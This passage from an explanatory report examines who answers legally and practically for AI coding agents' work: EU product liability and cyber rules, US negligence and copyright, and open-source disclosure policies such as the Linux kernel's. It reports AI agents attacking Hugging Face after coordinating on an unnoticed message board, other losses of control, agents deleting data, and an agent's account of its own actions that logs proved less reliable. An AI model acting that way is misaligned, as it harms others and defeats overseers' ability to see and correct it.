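If the agent's change instead makes the shop's phone app delete photos, a customer who loses family pictures can claim compensation, but a wedding photographer who loses a client's pictures can't, because those data are used for work. A customer who can restore the pictures from a backup for free doesn't automatically have a material loss to claim for.

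The customer could sue the firm that developed the app. If the shop sells the app under its own name, it counts as a manufacturer too, and the customer can demand the full amount from either company. Neither can use its terms of service to avoid this, because the directive forbids contracts that limit liability towards the injured person. The two companies can still dispute between themselves who finally pays.

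Proving a software defect is hard for somebody who can't see the code, so the directive provides some help:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the customer shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
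- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

A shopping app deleting photos is probably an obvious malfunction, so the customer wouldn't have to explain what the agent did. The company can try to rebut each presumption. It could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be hard to prove for a bug that a programmer could have found by reading the change.

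### Can the injured person sue the agent's provider?

Liability under the directive seems to depend on what the agent did. If somebody runs a coding agent on a home computer and it deletes their family photos, the agent is the product that caused the damage. The recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, including when customers use the software through the cloud. If the agent was defective, the provider would be liable even if its terms said that customers use the agent at their own risk. The directive wouldn't have covered most of the data in the Replit and PocketOS incidents, because it belonged to businesses.

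The photo-deleting app is a harder case because the provider's agent wrote the faulty code but isn't part of the app. The maker of a defective component can be liable, so a customer might argue that the code is a component that the provider supplied. The provider would reply that the firm developed the app using a tool the provider sold it, and that the maker of a text editor isn't liable for what people type. It could also cite the recitals, under which "mere source code" isn't a product. The provider seems to have the better argument, but the new rules haven't started to apply, so no court has decided the point under them.

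The 1985 directive still covers products that were on the market before 9 December 2026, but software can keep changing after its release. If the shop released its app in 2025 and an agent rewrites most of it in 2027, courts will also have to decide whether the result is still the old product, and therefore which rules apply.

The European Commission proposed a second law, a directive on AI liability, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it to be revived. They wanted AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the existing AI Act was enough. Product liability already covers some of what the Socialists and Greens want, but it excludes purely financial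 losses, which may be the most common kind when business software fails.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for manufacturers and lets authorities fine those that break them, even if nobody has suffered damage. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has somebody develop it, and markets it under their own name, even if an agent helped write the code.

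Manufacturers must assess their products' security risks, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and handle new vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones. If an agent adds a package that nobody at the firm has heard of, the firm must still check it.

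These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. It covers older products too. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has to do three things:

1. Send an early warning within 24 hours.
2. Send a fuller notification within 72 hours.
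3. Send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines. A team may struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline if an agent wrote the affected code and nobody on the team understands it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small firms don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

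The double charge probably wouldn't count as a security incident by itself, since nobody attacked the app. If the agent's retry code let a criminal trigger extra charges, that would be a vulnerability, and the firm would have to report it once it knew somebody was exploiting it. The shop's ordinary website may fall outside the act, which covers online services only as far as a product needs them to work. A phone app and the server behind it are much more likely to be covered. In July, according to TechInformed's *manufacturers face 24 hour eu cyber reporting deadline from september*, the Commission issued guidance on such boundaries with 67 examples, but the guidance isn't binding.

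A breach of mandatory security requirements can help an injured person establish a defect under the product liability directive, so a firm that skips its security duties may make a later lawsuit against it easier to win.

### Contract, negligence and product liability in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of the EU directive. Liability comes mainly from state law, so the result can differ by state.

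Liability in business disputes depends mostly on the contract. Sellers can usually exclude the standard warranties with conspicuous wording such as "as is", and courts generally enforce liability caps between companies unless the terms are grossly unfair or an exception applies. The payment example would therefore probably end much as the table shows. Customers could also use consumer protection laws, which a contract between the shop and the software firm can't override.

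Somebody without a useful contract could sue for negligence, which means showing that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A well-known guide comes from the judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it costs the firm $50 to have a developer read the payment change, and reading prevents a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss. The expected loss is $200, so skipping the review looks negligent. For an internal dashboard with a possible loss of $1,000, the expected loss is $10 and skipping it looks reasonable. Courts treat the formula as a way of thinking rather than a calculation, and in a real case nobody would know P so precisely.

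The firm might answer that hardly anybody in the industry still reads all of an agent's code. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few tugs carried them. There doesn't yet seem to be a leading judgment on whether releasing an agent's code unread is negligent.

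Even a careless firm might not owe the customers anything for negligence. Many states apply an "economic loss rule", which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses when nobody was hurt and no other property was damaged. Customers who paid twice would usually have to rely on contract or consumer law, as in Europe.

Product liability can apply without negligence, but American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. Traditional definitions centre on physical goods. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The decision shows that companies can't count on software being exempt, but it was an early ruling about a chatbot and a death, so it is weak guidance for software such as a payment app.

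California is testing in court what a developer owes the public when its own agents do harm. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a July attack by about 700 of the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of money and profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI replied that it had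 investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims. A win for California wouldn't settle who pays in the payment example, because OpenAI both made and ran these agents, with no separate customer to share the blame.

### Can anybody own code that an agent wrote?

A company can be liable for code that it doesn't own. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). That case was about a picture whose owner named a machine as its only author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human involvement would be enough for copyright.

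The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone, with the technology then available, didn't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can still have copyright in what they write themselves, in creative changes they make to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of it. On this view, the one-sentence request for a payment fix probably gives the firm no copyright in the agent's code. A developer who rewrote half of the code would have a claim to that half, to the extent that the rewriting was creative.

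Specification-driven development is an intermediate case. The developer may own a specification they wrote, but copyright protects its wording and not its ideas, and the agent still chose how to express those ideas in code. It isn't clear whether a very detailed specification and many rounds of correction would make the developer an author of the result, and there seems to be no court decision on this for agent-written software. The answer may also differ by country. British law has given copyright protection to computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, though the government has consulted on abolishing this.

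OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms assign users the companies' rights in the output, "if any", so the terms can't give users a copyright if nobody has one.

This matters most to a company whose product is the code. Suppose a competitor extracts the agent-written parts of the payment app from a phone and copies them. Without copyright, the firm may have no good claim. Its licence doesn't bind a competitor that never agreed to it, and trade secret law doesn't protect what anybody can lawfully work out from a published app. Code that stays on the firm's servers is safer, because it can remain a trade secret. A buyer of the firm would want to know how much of the code people wrote. So would anybody registering the code with the Copyright Office, which asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. Open-source projects have a similar problem, because their licences rely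 on copyright to impose conditions on people who copy the code.

Code that nobody owns can still infringe someone else's copyright. If the agent reproduces a protected part of another company's program, that company could sue the firm even if nobody there knew. GitHub's terms for Copilot leave this risk with the user, while OpenAI's protection for business customers may cover it. A firm that sells agent-written code therefore has good reason to check what its provider has promised about copying and to record which parts people wrote.

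## What rules and records keep a person answerable for agents' work?

Treude's idea of dividing responsibility by event works only if people can later tell who asked for a change, what wrote it and who accepted it. Repositories record names for each, but the names can mislead when agents do the work. Open-source projects have responded with rules ranging from disclosure requirements to outright bans, and nearly all these rules depend on contributors being honest.

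### Whose name is on the change?

Git stores two names with each commit, one for the author and one for whoever added the commit to the repository. Both are plain text, usually taken from the settings on the developer's computer, so an agent running there will often commit under the developer's name.

The account that opens the pull request doesn't settle the matter either. Russo explains that GitHub Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person who launched them. If a developer at the online shop gives a job to Codex, the pull request looks like the developer's own work, but if the job goes to Devin, the pull request appears under a bot's name and the shop may have to look elsewhere to find out who requested the change.

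Many agents' commits include a line that credits a co-author. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, looked for this line in 71,677 pull requests from six agents. It appeared in 95.7% of Devin's and 78.4% of Claude Code's, but only 1.2% of Codex's. In about two-thirds of the pull requests, at least one author and one committer had names that didn't match any known bot, so sorting by name would have credited most of the agents' pull requests to people.

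The line can also give a false impression of how projects treat agents' work. Projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests that had it and 77.5% of those that didn't, but this gap mostly reflected which agent people used rather than a penalty for being open about AI. Codex accounted for half of the data, hardly ever used the line and had a high merge rate. When Yu and colleagues left Codex out, the merge rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for pull requests with the line than for those without it.

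Records of review are often missing too. Only 24.2% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev's curated set received a formal review. Russo also found that projects merged agents' pull requests within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as people's. The developer who launched the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, but the repository wouldn't record that.

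### Four projects' rules

| Project | Rule | Main reason | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zig | No language models for issues, pull requests or comments, including translation | Review is a way to train new contributors | Maintainers can close the submission |
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | No content made with the help of AI language tools (since April 2024) | Copyright, quality and ethics | Mostly contributors' honesty |
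| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Any tool, but a person must read and review the output first and label substantial AI content | A contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review | Maintainers can label a submission "extractive" and stop reviewing it |
| Linux kernel | Any tool, but a person must take full responsibility and disclose significant use | Reviewers' time is scarce, and they need to trust submitters | Maintainers can reject work without detailed review |

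The two bans rest on different arguments. Gentoo's council said it could reconsider if a tool appeared that avoided its three concerns, so better models could weaken at least the argument about quality. Zig's argument doesn't depend on the quality of the code. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation has explained that maintainers spend time on a newcomer's first pull requests in the hope of gaining a trusted colleague. If the newcomer just passes the comments on to a model, the project may get a good patch but doesn't gain that colleague.

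Neither project can reliably detect AI-written code, since a contributor can delete the marks an agent leaves. A ban mainly helps with obvious cases, which a maintainer can then close without arguing about the code's quality. No one seems to have published measurements of how well either ban works.

LLVM's rule also forbids agents that act by themselves to post in the project's spaces without a person's approval. This includes review bots whose comments nobody has read. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the Linux kernel, by contrast, now has several models review each patch, partly to weed out findings that one model has made up.

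Posch also writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. That claim seems too strong, because Russo found a written policy in only seven of 316 projects. Russo's projects had all received agents' pull requests, though, so the sample probably contains fewer bans than usual.

### How the Linux kernel adopted a label and dropped it

Linux kernel developers have publicly argued about disclosure for over a year. In 2025, some of them wanted to add configuration files for AI assistants. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Vlastimil Babka objected that the project needed rules for people first, or contributors might assume the files were enough.

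Maintainers agreed on the outline of those rules at a summit late that year. A person had to be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) notes that Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement, promised to write it down but not to enforce it.

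The Linux kernel's written rules for AI-generated code rely on the "Signed-off-by" line, which the project had already used for many years. A contributor who adds this line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

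At first, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model. In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed replacing the names with "LLM" (large language model), because they gave AI companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Jonathan Corbet (2026) passed the proposal on for comment and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the line from patches.

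In the mailing-list discussion *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement because the data were flawed and nobody had made clear what they were for. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the attribution line was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. Another participant asked how much LLM help should count, since the same line would cover a patch written from a single prompt and one that the contributor had carefully reviewed. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had done, such as design, code or tests.

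The Linux kernel adopted the shorter label on 20 August. By October, Levin was proposing to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the test versions of Linux 7.3 had the label, while developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it.

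Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations are still necessary even if some people don't follow them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, rejected restricting tools and said that what matters is whether developers understand what they are doing. By early November the requirement was no longer in the kernel's documentation.

Pinchart's point remains in another document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which asks contributors to describe the tools they used, the prompts, the parts affected and how they tested the result. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes LWN's account of this year's summit, where maintainers preferred to have this information in the cover letter. The cover letter is the email that introduces a set of patches, and it usually stays in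 the mailing list's archive rather than in the code's history. LPAR objects that when a terrible defect turns up, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the code.

LPAR is right that tracing will be harder, but the label was already a poor guide to which commits used AI. Suppose 40 of every 100 commits used AI and only 10 of those were labelled. Then 30 of the 90 unlabelled commits would also have used AI. If 3% of AI-assisted commits and 2% of the others were faulty, the fault rate would be 3% in the labelled group and about 2.3% in the unlabelled group. Comparing the groups would therefore show a difference of about 0.7 percentage points, when the real difference is 1 point. People who follow labelling rules may also be more careful than average, which would further distort the comparison.

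It isn't clear that anybody was making such comparisons anyway. In September, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. Ana Maria Constantin pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026) that the label could have helped test his claim, but nobody had checked.

### Responding to floods of poor submissions

With an agent, someone can produce in a minute a bug report that takes a maintainer an hour to disprove. One response is to stop paying for reports, as curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did for security reports in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability.

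A few months later, Stenberg reported that a flood of good reports, most written with AI, had largely replaced the nonsense. Better models probably explain much of this change, so it is weak evidence that ending the payments worked. The change also suggests that filtering out bad submissions won't be enough, because maintainers still have to spend time on the good ones.

The kernel project gives more of the work to the submitter. An AI assistant that finds a bug is supposed to demonstrate it with a small program, write a fix, test the fix and state what it couldn't test. It must leave submission to a person. According to the documentation, maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

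These steps are only text, which an agent may ignore. Maintainers have firmer control over how they spend their own time. They can ask for extra tests, give AI-generated patches a lower priority, or ask the contributor to explain the code. Asking for an explanation takes little effort and gets closer to what Torvalds cares about than a label does, although a contributor could ask a model to write the explanation too.

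### Four documents for one change

A disclosure label shows at most that AI was involved. Hassan and colleagues propose keeping records of the decisions as well, in four kinds of document stored under version control. They could work like this for the payment app described earlier, in which an agent's fix for slow banks charged customers twice:

1. **The briefing.** The developer writes down the goal and its limits. Payments should go through when a bank is slow, and no customer may pay twice for the same order. (This overlaps with specification-driven development.)
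2. **The consultation request.** The agent finds that after five seconds without a reply, it can't tell whether the bank has taken the money. It asks whether to send the charge again or to check with the bank first, which is slower.
3. **The merge-readiness pack.** After the developer has chosen to check first, the agent writes the code and submits it with evidence. This might include tests with a simulated bank that replies after one, six and 30 seconds, and a note that nobody has tested what happens if the server crashes halfway.
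4. **The versioned decision.** The developer accepts the change, rejects it or asks for more evidence. Hassan and colleagues want a decision like this in answer to every consultation request as well as every merge-readiness pack.

A year later, the firm could see that somebody had considered the risk of a double charge, and could see what they decided and what evidence they had.

The consultation request is the weak point, because the agent has to notice that there is something to ask. The agent that caused the double charges saw no problem with sending the charge again, so it would have made no request and offered the original tests as evidence. The fault would still have occurred, even though the firm's documents were in order.

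The briefing gives the developer a way to catch this. If it includes the rule that nobody may pay twice, the developer can ask which test covers that rule and learn that none does. But this only works if the developer thought of the rule and asks about it.

Hassan and colleagues call their proposal a vision and a "conceptual scaffold", and they don't test whether it reduces faults. The proposal would also add paperwork. A developer who gets 30 consultation requests a day may start approving them out of habit, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with permission requests. Reserving the full set of documents for changes that could do serious harm seems sensible.

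### What can a record establish?

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Log of prompts and tool calls | Which commands the agent ran, when, and what came back | Why the model chose them, or whether anybody read the log |
| Cryptographic signature on a commit | That someone or something with the right key signed exactly this content | Whether the owner of the key read it |
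| "Signed-off-by" line | Which person is supposed to have accepted responsibility | Whether they reviewed the code, or even typed the line |
| Named owner | Who has to explain a failure | Whether they could have prevented it |

A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge than a line of text, but an agent on a developer's computer may be able to use the developer's key. A key on a separate device that the developer has to touch for each signature would prevent that, though it wouldn't show that the developer had read what they were signing.

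Logs are more reliable than the agent's own account, as the Replit case showed. They need to be stored where the agent can't edit them, and somebody has to review them. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Russo notes that people had seen signs of the board weeks earlier but hadn't recognised in time what they meant. The records made it possible to reconstruct the attack afterwards.

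### Can somebody answer for work they couldn't check?

None of these records gives the named person any control over the work. Suppose the payment firm makes one developer the owner of all its agents' changes, and 40 arrive every week. The developer signs each one after a quick look. If a fault then charges customers twice, the firm can tell the shop who owned the change, but that developer never had a realistic chance of finding the fault.

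The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The developer absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, which protects the managers who designed the process and leaves them with less reason to fix it. Hassan and colleagues cite research suggesting that more automation tends to shift the risk from mistakes in doing the work to mistakes in supervising it. If so, the signature would make the developer responsible for the part of the job that people are most likely to get wrong.

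This is a strong objection to a signature that is supposed to mean "I checked this code", but it doesn't show that nobody can be answerable. People at the firm still chose to delegate the fix, rely on those tests and release the change unread, and they could have chosen differently without understanding any of the code. For example, if they had first released the change to 1% of customers and watched the results before extending the release, about 20 people would have paid twice instead of 2,000.

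If responsibility goes with these decisions, it will often fall on somebody more senior than the person who signed. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of pull requests. A developer there who approved changes without comment made a choice, but within limits somebody else had set. Contributors to the kernel, by contrast, don't have to submit patches, and under its guidelines they shouldn't submit changes they can't understand and defend. Asking them to take full responsibility therefore seems fair, but it is less fair to ask this of an employee who can't refuse.

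A manager might use this reply as an excuse, saying that the agent had to pass the tests and did, so there is nothing more to answer for. The manager should also have to explain why those tests were enough for code that takes people's money, given what the firm knew at the time. The briefing and the evidence pack would help here, because they show what the firm had considered before the failure.

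Some faults will get past any reasonable set of checks, and it may be wrong to blame anybody for them. Somebody still has to explain what happened and put it right. Who pays is a separate question of law and contract.

People would sign off more honestly if they stated what they had done. Ryabitsev's version of the kernel's label listed the model's part in the work, and a sign-off could do the same for the human part: "I chose the tests and read the code that resends payments, but not the rest." This wouldn't stop people from signing out of habit, and they can also repeat a standard sentence without thinking. But the next reviewer would know which code nobody had read and could act on that.
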